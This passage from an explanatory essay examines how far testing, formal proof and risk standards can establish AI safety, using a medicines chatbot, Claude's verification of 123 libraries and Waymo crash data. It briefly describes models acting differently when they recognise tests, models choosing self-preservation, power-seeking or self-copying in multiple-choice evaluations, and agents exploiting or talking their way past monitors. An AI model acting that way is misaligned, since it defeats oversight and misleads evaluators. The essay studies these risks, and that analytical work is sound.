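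For a clean record, the least favourable prior is simple. Let θ be the assessor's starting confidence that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious goal g, and let t be the limit she wants to establish. In the worst case, the system either only just meets the goal, with probability θ, or only just breaks the limit. After n clean tests, her confidence that the system meets the limit is at least

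> θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − t)ⁿ]

The table applies this to the medicines chatbot, with a goal of one lethal answer in a hundred million and a limit of one in ten million.

| Starting confidence that the chatbot meets the goal | Clean answers needed for 95 percent confidence that it meets the limit |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 57 million |
| 50 percent | 33 million |
| 80 percent | 17 million |
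| 90 percent | 8 million |
| 95 percent | None |

An assessor who starts 90 percent confident needs about a quarter of the 30 million answers that the rule of three requires, but starting at 50 percent doesn't reduce the number at all. In the bottom row, the assessor was already confident enough before any testing, so the whole claim depends on whether that confidence was justified. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly concludes that the method could make the test mileage for driverless cars feasible if assessors already have fairly high confidence in them.

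A developer's past successes justify only limited confidence in its next system. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has worked n times out of n, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it works next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that chance is only about 92 percent. Even this figure assumes that the new system is like the old ones and that somebody has verified that all ten met their very demanding targets.

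Design evidence is better but scarce for AI. Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody understands how machine-learning systems work well enough to be confident that they contain no serious faults. They would rather surround the AI with simpler components and base their confidence on those. Zhao and colleagues also suggest this for cars, where a conventional safety system could stop the car if the driving software made a mistake. For the chatbot, a short conventional program could block any dose above a listed maximum, and engineers could check that program thoroughly.

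Developers who start with strong confidence in a system can also spread its testing over its life. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an assessor who is 95 percent confident that a system has no faults. If she then sees n hours without a failure, she can expect about 10n more failure-free hours. With only a few copies in use, the first year might add up to 100,000 hours, so 10,000 hours of testing would be enough to approve that year's use. The record from that year then supports approval for a longer period with more copies. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of driverless cars, objects that this exposes early users to more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree but consider it ethical if the risk is tolerable from the start.

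An assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when she tries to use failure records conservatively. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examine this problem for a monitor that can override a driverless car's planned move. The monitor can fail by intervening when the move was safe or by not intervening when it was dangerous. The assessor can go wrong in this way if the records don't show which kind of failure occurred.

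### When use differs from the tests

All these calculations assume that the tests are like a random sample of future use. For AI, this assumption can fail in several ways, and adding more tests of the same kind doesn't help.

The tests may be too similar. If testers write 100 questions and have a program rephrase each one a hundred times, they get 10,000 tests, but the chatbot may treat all the versions of a question alike. In the worst case, they learn only as much as they would from 100 independent tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 percent instead of 0.03 percent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to cases where one failure may make another more or less likely, but the assessor has to state how confident she is that the tests are related.

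People may also start to use the system differently. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 test questions were about babies and the chatbot answered them all safely. The upper bound on the rate of lethal answers to such questions is then 3 percent, which matters little while they make up only one question in a hundred. If the chatbot becomes popular with parents and a fifth of all questions are about babies, lethal answers about babies alone could make up 0.6 percent of all answers. That is 20 times the original bound for the whole chatbot, even though the software hasn't changed.

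After a developer updates the system, the old record is evidence about a different system. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a bug fix can introduce a new fault, which could be worse than the old one by any amount. If the chatbot answers 10,000 questions a day and its developer updates it every month, each version gives about 300,000 answers. Even a month without failures shows only that the version's failure rate is below one in 100,000, which is a hundred times the health service's limit. Zhao and colleagues have a way to carry over part of the old record, but the assessor needs a good reason to believe that the new version is at least as safe. She might have one if the developer only corrected a spelling mistake on the welcome screen, but she rarely would if it retrained the model.

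Hostile users search for questions that make a system fail, and they share what they find. A weakness that ordinary users would hit once in a billion questions can cause failures every day once somebody posts it online. Attackers can also repeat a question. If it has a one in 1,000 chance of producing a forbidden answer, someone who asks it 3,000 times has a 95 percent chance of getting at least one. Developers therefore need to know how much effort an attacker needs to make the system fail, which they can't learn from its failure rate on typical questions.

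Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. An AI model can do something similar without being programmed to, by picking up on signs that a situation is artificial. A million tests without a failure would then show only how the model behaves in tests. Developers can make tests more realistic or check samples of real use, but to apply the rule of three they have to assume that the model didn't notice the difference.

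### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

A count of failures leaves out how close each harmless answer came to being harmful. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these near misses to predict failures that don't appear in the tests. Most of the team worked at the AI company Anthropic.

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer one time and a harmful one the next. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the question's elicitation probability. Testers can estimate it by asking the question many times. They can also compute the model's probability of giving a particular harmful answer, even when that probability is tiny.

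Most of the danger usually comes from a few questions with unusually high probabilities of failure, and Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability rises in a regular way as the number of questions grows. Suppose the worst question in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁸, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, so the method predicts that it will halve again with each further tenfold increase. The worst question in 10,000 should then have a probability of 10⁻², or 1 percent, the worst in 100,000 a probability of 10 percent, and the worst in a million about 30 percent. A thousand tests could therefore produce no failures and still give reason to expect serious trouble after release.

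To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared each forecast with the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent for forecasts that used 900 requests to predict the result for 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. But the average error, on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off.

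Jones and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions to test whether a model would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere under different standing instructions from developers, such as to act as a health assistant. Their forecasts of the model's highest probability of choosing the bad option were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. They caution that a model may act differently when it isn't picking from a list.

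The method assumes that future questions come from the same source as the test questions, so it doesn't cover new kinds of use or attackers who adapt. It relies on the ten highest scores in the sample, so it is sensitive to which questions the testers happened to include. Jones and colleagues checked it only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, while popular chatbots answer billions of questions. Butler and Finelli's warning about software applies here too, since a trend may not continue beyond the range where we can measure it. The forecasts also have no margin of error, so a developer gets an estimate of the rate t but no confidence c. A developer who sees a high forecast can fix the model before release, but a low forecast doesn't show that the model is safe.

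### What tests do establish

Tests can show that a system meets a fixed limit on failures if the limit is modest enough. If a system completes 3,000 independent, realistic tests without failing, we can say with 95 percent confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses. That may be enough for an assistant that sorts email. Tests also help developers compare two versions of a system and find faults they can fix, neither of which requires proof that failures are extremely rare.

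Tests are better at refuting strong claims than at supporting them. If the chatbot gives one lethal answer in a test, even after millions of safe ones, the claim that it cannot do so is false. If it gives one to a patient, the claim of zero harm is false too. The developer can fix the fault and make the same claims about the next version, but that version does not yet have a track record.

When the limit is above zero, the significance of a single failure depends on how many questions testers have asked. Suppose the limit is one lethal answer in ten million. If testers find a lethal answer in their first 10,000 questions, they should reject the chatbot, because a chatbot that met the limit would have at most a 0.1 percent chance of failing so soon. If they find only one in ten million questions, the chatbot may well meet the limit.

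Testers can prove that failure is impossible only when they can try every case. A tic-tac-toe board has at most 19,683 arrangements of noughts, crosses and blanks, so a computer can check a fixed program's move in every one of them. Nobody can do this for a chatbot, because even a vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ strings of 20 words, and the chatbot may answer the same string differently each time.

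## What mathematical proof can guarantee

A proof can cover cases that nobody has tested. Nobody has added every pair of even numbers, but we know the sum is always even, because any two even numbers have the form 2a and 2b, and their sum is 2(a + b). If engineers could prove something similar about the medicines chatbot, they wouldn't need 30 million test answers. Some researchers argue that other mathematical results rule out this kind of guarantee for AI.

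### Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. Computer scientists call this question the halting problem. Suppose a program called H could answer it. Someone could then write a program that runs H on its own code and does the opposite of what H predicts, looping forever if H predicts it will stop and stopping if H predicts it will loop forever. H would be wrong either way, so H can't exist.

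Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953 to any property that concerns what programs do, rather than how their code is written, and that some programs have and others don't. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has such a property. One example is "gives a lethal dose at some point."

The proof turns a safety checker into a solution to the halting problem. Suppose a checker C could tell whether any program would ever give a lethal dose. Take any program M and any input i, and write a new program that does two things:

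1. Run M on i and throw away whatever M prints.
2. Print a lethal dose.

The new program reaches the second step only if M stops on i. So C's answer about whether the new program gives a lethal dose would also settle whether M stops on i. C would then solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so C can't exist. Other properties need a different second step, but the argument is the same.

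Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used this construction in 2021 with "harm humans" as the second step. They concluded that nobody can write a program that recognises every harmful program, so nobody can guarantee containing a superintelligent AI. Yampolskiy uses similar results to argue that advanced AI can't be fully verified or controlled. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) list more than forty limits that may apply to AI and conclude that the logical ones "deny 100%-guarantees for security". They mark several of the limits as unproved and list the uncontrollability of AI as holding only "under degenerate conditions".

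### What the impossibility results leave open

Rice's theorem rules out a method that correctly decides, for every program, whether it is safe. It still allows proofs that particular programs are safe. For example, it is easy to prove that a program that can only print "Ask a pharmacist" never gives a lethal dose. The theorem also allows a checker that is right about many programs and answers "don't know" about the rest.

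A regulator who has to judge every program that companies submit will face some she can't decide. She could avoid this by requiring each company to submit a proof that its program follows her rule, and rejecting any program without one. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because a computer can always check a finished proof. She would reject some safe programs whose developers couldn't find a proof, but she would never approve a program that breaks her rule. Alfonseca and colleagues move too quickly from "no program can recognise all harmful AI" to "nobody can contain it", because a containment system can block every program it can't verify.

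Rice's theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. With limited memory, a checker could in principle try every case, as it can for tic-tac-toe, but one megabit of memory has 2^1,000,000 possible states, far too many for any computer to go through.

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that this practical difficulty is as fatal as the theoretical one. He classes verifying an AI's safety as coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Because a single bad input makes a system unsafe, a checker may have to examine every possible input to show that the system is safe, and each extra bit of input doubles the number of possibilities. Yao concludes that no system can be both AI and "safety-critical" in the engineering sense.

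That conclusion is too strong, because it concerns the worst case, and a particular system may be much easier to check. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues showed that checking a common type of neural network is just as hard in general, but in the same paper they proved facts about real networks. These networks came from an experimental system that steers drones away from collisions, and each had 300 artificial neurons. The researchers proved, for example, that the networks would not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead, within a stated range, and approaching. Today's language models are many millions of times larger, so this success offers little hope of verifying one.

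Yao also argues that safe systems make up a vanishingly small share of all possible systems. This is weak evidence that people can't build one, because something that rare can still be easy to find. Whole numbers, for example, are easy to find on the number line even though they make up none of its length.

### Safety, trust and general intelligence

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the same time, under strict definitions of these terms. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may reply "don't know". It is trusted if people assume it is safe. It is an AGI if it has at least some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

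The proof uses a program that sends the AI system the question "Does this program always stop?" If the system answers yes, the program loops forever, and otherwise it stops. A safe system can't answer yes, because the program would then loop and the answer would be false. So the system gives some other answer, and the program stops. Anyone who trusts the system can follow this reasoning and prove that the program stops, but the system can never answer yes. A human can therefore solve a problem that the system can't, so the system isn't an AGI.

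Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results for planning, for finding routes through networks, and for systems that give accurate probabilities instead of definite answers. They accept that looser definitions might allow all three qualities at once.

The theorem doesn't count against safe AI as much as its title suggests. It shows that a system that never makes a false claim can't answer certain questions about its own answers. A medicines chatbot would harm nobody by declining such questions. People have the same limitation, since you can't correctly answer yes or no to "Will you answer no to this question?" The definition of safety also covers only false claims, but a system can harm someone with a true one, for example by giving accurate instructions for making a poison.

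### Designing a system so that a proof is possible

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept Rice's theorem and suggest working around it. A developer would start with components already proven to have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, rather than build a system first and look for a proof afterwards. For example, if two programs always stop, a program that runs one and then the other also always stops.

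Their simplest design is a filter. A program called a judge function checks each question and answer, then accepts or rejects the answer. If it rejects the answer, the system sends a stock reply that the judge accepts. No rejected answer can reach the user, whatever the model does. The proof takes one line and holds even if nobody understands the model.

The model has to finish its answer, because otherwise the judge has nothing to check. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of calculation for each output, so it always finishes. A language model keeps producing text until it generates an end marker, which may never happen, so developers set a maximum length. An agent that repeatedly calls a language model could also run forever, so Melo and colleagues propose a counter that shuts it down after a set number of steps.

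They acknowledge that a system that always stops can still do harm, and that the hard part is writing the judge function. AI companies already put filters around their chatbots, but these are usually trained models, which make mistakes. With such a filter, a developer can prove only that users never see an answer the filter rejected, not that they never see a harmful one.

The design also needs at least one acceptable reply to every question. A stock refusal can't always fill that role, because it can itself cause harm, as it did for the woman with chest pain. A judge that checks one answer at a time can also miss harm that builds up over several answers. It might approve a safe dose of a painkiller at noon and another at one o'clock, although the two together are dangerous.

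### How formal verification works

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system, as modelled, meets its specification. Suppose a hospital has a short program that multiplies a patient's weight in kilograms by 15 to get a dose in milligrams, capped at 1,000.

Engineers first need a model, a mathematical description of what the program's instructions do and how the computer carries them out. Then they write a specification, an exact statement of what the program must or must not do. Here the specification could be "For every weight, the dose is at most 1,000 milligrams."

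The proof has two cases. If 15 times the weight is at most 1,000, the program outputs that number. If it is more than 1,000, the program outputs 1,000. The output is within the limit in both cases, and the two cases cover every weight anyone could enter.

Finally, a proof checker, such as the widely used Rocq or Lean, confirms that each step follows from the earlier ones by the rules of logic. Checkers let people rely on proofs written by AI. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the model can try again. The checker is a small program that experts can examine closely.

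A checker can't determine whether the specification is the right one. Suppose a father enters 22, his daughter's weight in pounds, instead of 10, her weight in kilograms. The program outputs 330 milligrams instead of 150. The proof is still correct, because 330 is below the limit of 1,000. The engineers could strengthen the specification to require exactly 15 milligrams per kilogram up to the limit, but the program would still receive only the number 22, with no indication that it was in pounds.

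People therefore often keep control of the specification even when AI does the rest. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) had AI agents prove that parts of a data-compression library use memory safely. The agents wrote the proofs over 1,595 sessions and Rocq checked them, while humans made the final decisions about the models and specifications.

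### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

Formal verification used to be too slow for most software. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel (the central program that controls what everything else on a computer may do), which took experts 20 person-years to verify. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported that the AI model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents this as evidence that verification is no longer impractical for most projects. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks.

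The project started from fuzz tests, in which a computer feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any makes it crash. Claude turned each of 239 such tests into a statement to prove: for any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. There are more than 10¹⁵⁰˙⁰⁰⁰˙⁰⁰⁰ such inputs, so testing could not have established this. The proofs, which Rocq checked, run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

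Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. One of them, in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them. Claude fixed bugs before completing some of the proofs, so those proofs apply only to the repaired code, not the old version.

The guarantee has narrow limits:

- It covers crashes and memory errors, not wrong results. An image library that turned every photograph upside down could pass.
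- It covers the code that the 239 test programs use, and the libraries may have bugs elsewhere.
- It assumes one thread, meaning that the program does one thing at a time, and a self-contained program that doesn't load other code as it runs.
- It applies to a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V chip, and most servers and phones use other kinds of chip. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a similar proof for a program on the x86 chips that are common in servers.

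The comparison with seL4 therefore somewhat overstates what Claude did. The seL4 team proved that the kernel does everything its specification requires, which is a much stronger claim than that it doesn't crash. Claude did prove some stronger claims, for instance that the Linux kernel's version of the compression program zlib follows the published standard. Even so, proofs about ordinary software now take far less work than they used to.

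Claude wrote proofs about conventional programs, but the project proved nothing about Claude itself. People can read a conventional program's instructions and say exactly what counts as a crash. Nobody has a comparable specification for Claude's own answers.

### Bugs in verified software

Programs with correct proofs can still fail. kirancodes.me describes an experiment on a version of zlib that ten AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. The author used Claude to attack it with 105 million test runs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), on jmason.ie, reports that the application's own code had no memory errors. But the tests found two bugs in parts that the proofs didn't cover, one of them in the runtime, the supporting software that Lean programs need to run.

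Symbolic Software (2026) describes a more serious case. In November 2025 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that part of libcrux, a cryptography library known for its formal verification, produced different keys and signatures on different computers from the same starting data. Symbolic Software accuses the field of overpromising. Cryspen, which developed libcrux, answers in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that verification can remove whole classes of bugs from large parts of a program, which lets testers concentrate on the rest.

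Both are right, and the dispute is partly about what buyers take "formally verified" to mean. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, complains that people use the phrase to mean many different things. Like "safe", it is incomplete until someone says which property the engineers proved, of which part of the system, and under which assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes choosing the right model and specification.

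### Guaranteed Safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and colleagues proposed extending this approach from software to the effects of AI on the world. Their programme, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in that world model.

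For an AI that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid, the world model would describe how power flows through the lines, how often equipment breaks and how demand varies with the weather. The specification might require the chance of a regional blackout to stay below one in a thousand per year. The verifier would have to show that the AI's decisions meet this requirement, given the world model. Since the world model can include probabilities, the result can be a fixed limit on risk rather than a claim that harm is impossible.

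Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded this work since 2024 through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. The three components have not advanced equally. Claude's proofs show that AI can now do much of a verifier's work for conventional software, but nobody has yet produced a guarantee of this kind for a general-purpose model that deals with the public. Such a guarantee would require a world model that includes people and a specification of what must not happen to them.

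Andrew Dickson set out the best-known objections in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that proofs are about symbols, so we can prove things about a description of the physical world but not about the world itself, and our descriptions are rough. The most worrying threats are among the hardest to describe. To prove that a DNA-printing machine will never make anything harmful to people, one would need to predict how any DNA sequence affects the human body, which biologists are nowhere near able to do. A proof about a real machine would also depend on detailed measurements of it, and inspectors would have to keep checking that nobody had altered it and no part had worn out. Dickson also doubted that AI would improve quickly enough to solve these problems before it became dangerous.

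The first objection is true, but it applies to all engineering. Engineers design bridges using approximate models of steel and wind, and allow a margin for error. A cautious world model can also include such a margin. The DNA machine could print only sequences from an approved list, and its makers could prove, without a complete theory of biology, that it prints nothing else. Scientists could not print a new sequence until someone added it to the list, and the list might contain mistakes, but the machine would be much safer than one with no restrictions.

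Dickson's doubts about the pace of AI look weaker since October 2026, at least for proofs about software. But writing proofs faster doesn't supply the missing biological knowledge, so his main objection stands for any AI whose effects depend on how human bodies or societies respond.

### From the proof to the world

Even a proof about software depends on the physical machine that runs it. A proof about the dosing program assumes that a number in the computer's memory stays the same until the program changes it. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that this assumption is often false. If a program rapidly and repeatedly reads the same row of memory cells, electrical disturbance can change bits in the neighbouring rows. The following year, researchers at Google used this effect, called rowhammer, to take control of a computer through a program that should have had very limited access. In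 the dosing program, one changed bit could turn the limit of 1,000 milligrams into 9,192, even though the proof is still valid.

Engineers can respond by using error-correcting memory and by adding rowhammer to their models. But they can do this only for faults they know about, and probably nobody who verified software before 2014 considered this one.

We can put the effect of such assumptions in a formula. If a proof shows that harm can't happen as long as its assumptions hold, then

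> chance of harm ≤ chance that at least one assumption is false

If there is a one in 10,000 chance each year that something corrupts the dosing program's memory, the proof alone can't show that the risk of harm is below one in 10,000 a year. The real risk may be lower, since most corrupted bits won't affect a dose. A proof can therefore rule out harm only within its model. The developer still needs evidence that the model's assumptions hold, and much of it comes from testing. For example, the October project also produced a verified interpreter, a program that runs other programs, for part of the Python language. To check whether its specification matched real Python, its makers compared the two on 1.7 million random programs, and the results agreed 99.95 percent of the time.

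The specification is a bigger problem than the hardware when the harm is hard to define. A specification for the medicines chatbot might forbid it to recommend more than a certain number of milligrams. But the chatbot could still tell someone to "finish the bottle", or recommend an ordinary dose to a person whose kidneys can't clear the drug. To rule out every lethal answer, the specification would have to convert every way of expressing a dose into a number and include medical facts about the person asking. Demeaning or manipulative answers are even harder to specify, because people disagree about which answers those are, even after reading the whole conversation.

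A developer could train a second model to recognise harmful answers and use its classifications as the specification. That specification would be exact, but it would include the second model's mistakes. A proof would show only that the chatbot never gives an answer that the second model classifies as harmful.

### Proving a small monitor instead of the model

Nobody can yet prove much about a large model, but engineers can prove properties of the simpler components that Bloomfield and Rushby would put around it. Suppose an AI decides how fast a hospital pump delivers a painkiller into a patient's vein. A monitor, which is a short conventional program between the AI and the pump's motor, adds up how much the patient has received in the past four hours. If the AI's next instruction would take the total above a doctor's limit, the monitor stops the pump and calls a nurse.

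Engineers can prove that the pump never delivers more than the limit in any four-hour period, whatever the AI does. The proof doesn't depend on the AI's training or its billions of parameters, so it would still hold if someone replaced the AI with a better one or with a random number generator. The hospital could therefore update the model without repeating the proof.

The proof holds only if every instruction passes through the monitor, the motor and sensors work, and the AI cannot change the limit or rewrite the monitor's code. There must also be a safe action to take when the monitor steps in. Stopping a painkiller is usually safe, at least until a nurse arrives, but stopping a drug that keeps a patient's heart beating could kill the patient. Similarly, making a driverless car brake hard on a motorway can cause the crash that the monitor was meant to prevent.

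What a monitor can guarantee is also limited. The pump's monitor doesn't help a patient left in agony by too little painkiller, and it can't detect that somebody has loaded the wrong drug. The engineers could add rules for some of these cases, but each rule would need a reliable measurement.

For a software agent, the monitor can control access. Engineers could prove that an agent has no way to change a company's database except through a gate that refuses deletions. The proof would be valuable against an agent that looks for bugs to exploit, because it would rule out whole classes of them. It wouldn't stop the agent from misusing the access it does have, for example by filling the database with false records, or from persuading an employee to let deletions through.

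A chatbot is the hardest of these cases because its output is ordinary language. Engineers could prove that a short program blocks any dose above a listed maximum, but a monitor that recognised every dangerous sentence would have to understand language about as well as the chatbot does. That monitor would probably be another large model, and engineers would have no proof for it either.

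## Ways of setting an acceptable level of risk

A regulator who allows some risk has to decide how much. Three methods are common: setting a fixed numerical limit, making operators reduce risk until further reductions would cost far too much, and comparing the system with whatever does the task now. A system can pass one of these tests and fail another.

If a million patients each ask the medicines chatbot ten questions a year, and one answer in ten million is lethal, the chatbot gives one lethal answer a year on average. Whether that is acceptable depends on the method used to set the acceptable level of risk.

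### A fixed numerical limit

A regulator applies a fixed limit by comparing an estimate of the actual risk, usually one person's chance of dying in a year, with a maximum set in advance. If the estimate is above the maximum, the operator has to reduce the risk or stop.

The best-known figures are in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a 2001 guide by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work.

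| Yearly risk of death | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable below | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

HSE calls the risks in between "tolerable", meaning that people put up with them for some benefit, provided the operator keeps them as low as reasonably practicable. One in a million is far below the average person's annual chance of dying from any cause, which is about one in a hundred averaged over a lifetime. Risktec, a safety consultancy, explains that HSE set the upper limit for workers at one in 1,000 because that was roughly the risk people already faced in mining, quarrying, demolition and deep-sea fishing.

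The average patient who uses the chatbot has a one in a million chance each year of getting a lethal answer, which is the upper limit of what HSE calls "broadly acceptable". But an anxious patient who asks 1,000 questions a year has a one in 10,000 chance, which is the most HSE would tolerate for a member of the public.

HSE admits that its upper limits on risk "rarely bite", because most industries do much better. In 1999–2000 about one construction worker in 21,000 died at work, a rate roughly a twentieth of the maximum. Because nearly everyone meets these limits, they do little to make anyone safer.

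A low average can also hide a risk that people find intolerable. The yearly risk of death from domestic gas was about one in 1.5 million across Britain, but higher for tenants whose landlords skipped safety checks, and HSE took action against those landlords. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government started licensing adventure centres, even though few people had died at them. The public expected very high standards from anyone who took children on dangerous activities.

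Huemer objected that limiting each person's risk ignores how many people are at risk. HSE partly meets this objection with a separate limit for disasters, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site should happen no more than once in 5,000 years. HSE derived the figure from Canvey Island, a cluster of chemical and oil plants on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after Parliament discussed it.

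### As low as reasonably practicable

The second method is to decide whether the operator should add a safety measure by comparing the measure's cost with the value of the harm it would prevent. This requires a judgment of how far the cost may exceed that value.

British courts defined the test in 1949, after a miner died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, the Court of Appeal said that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner may refuse a precaution only if that burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would let an owner refuse any measure that cost even slightly more than it was worth.

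HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives a worked example of a chemical plant that will operate for 25 years, with a one in 100,000 chance of an explosion each year. The chance over the plant's whole life is therefore one in 4,000. The table shows how HSE values the harm, in 2003 prices.

| Result of an explosion | People | Value of preventing each case | Total value × 1/4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
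| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | | £9,283 |

Removing the risk is therefore worth about £9,300. HSE then multiplies this by a disproportion factor, which is larger for greater risks. It thinks a factor above 10 is unlikely even for this explosion, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000. If a new valve would remove the risk for £60,000, the company should buy it, even though that is more than six times what removing the risk is worth, but it could refuse a valve that costs £500,000.

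Suppose a second program would catch half of the chatbot's lethal answers and so prevent one death every two years. At HSE's 2003 value, that is worth about £670,000 a year. With a disproportion factor of 2, the health service should pay for the program if it costs less than about £1.3 million a year, even though the average patient's risk is already low. If twice as many patients used the chatbot, the program would be worth twice as much, but a limit on each patient's risk would stay the same.

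This method is only as accurate as its probability estimate. If the plant's engineers thought an explosion was a hundred times less likely than it was, the company should have been willing to spend £9.3 million, not £93,000. HSE warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and estimates for a new AI system could be much worse. The operator usually does the calculation and pays for the safety measure, so it has a reason to overstate costs and understate risks.

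HSE limits this temptation with several rules. An operator may count only its own costs but must count the benefits to everyone. It can't use the calculation to avoid established good practice unless it shows that its alternative is at least as effective. It also can't justify a risk above the fixed maximum this way, because otherwise a very dangerous plant could stay open on the grounds that making it safer was too expensive.

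Good practice is harder to identify in AI, because the field is young and changes quickly. A regulator could require whatever the best companies do, but HSE points out that applying such a rule across industries would mean making furniture factories as clean as medicine factories. The rule also sets no maximum risk, so OpenAI's protections for teenagers could be "industry-leading", as the company calls them, and still be inadequate.

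### Comparison with whatever does the task now

The third method is to compare the AI's rate of harm with that of a human driver, doctor or other comparator doing the same task. A regulator needs both rates, measured in the same way and under similar conditions, and has to decide whether the AI must match the comparator or beat it by some margin.

Britain chose this method for self-driving vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles intended to ensure that the vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that their use makes roads in Great Britain safer overall. The first aim is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. The Act doesn't give a crash rate for careful and competent drivers.

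There is now a large record for comparing driverless cars with human drivers in the United States. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table compares their crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts are calculated from the differences Waymo published. The confidence intervals are calculated from those counts using a standard method, and they treat the human figure as exact.

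| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95 percent | 85 to 99 percent |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82 percent | 77 to 85 percent |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82 percent | 79 to 85 percent |

The difference is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance. The figures include crashes that were entirely someone else's fault, and they count injuries to anyone involved, not just Waymo's passengers. They can't be used to compare deaths alone, because they combine deaths with serious injuries. Waymo's mileage is only now close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed for that comparison if the cars never had a fatal crash.

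The human benchmark raises a larger doubt. Waymo uses police records of passenger vehicle crashes in the same counties, leaves out motorways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure to account for the roughly 32 percent of injury crashes that American drivers don't report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent rather than 82.

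The benchmark also varies a lot between cities, as the rates of injury crashes per million miles show.

| City | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65 percent |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71 percent |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90 percent |

Waymo's cars crashed slightly more often in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but they compare much better with human drivers in San Francisco because the human crash rate there is more than three times as high.

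These are average drivers, not careful and competent ones. Waymo has compared how well its cars avoid collisions with a model of a sober, attentive driver, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. Careful drivers would need to have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than average to match Waymo's cars. If careful drivers had half as many as average, Waymo's cars would still have about 64 percent fewer than those drivers.

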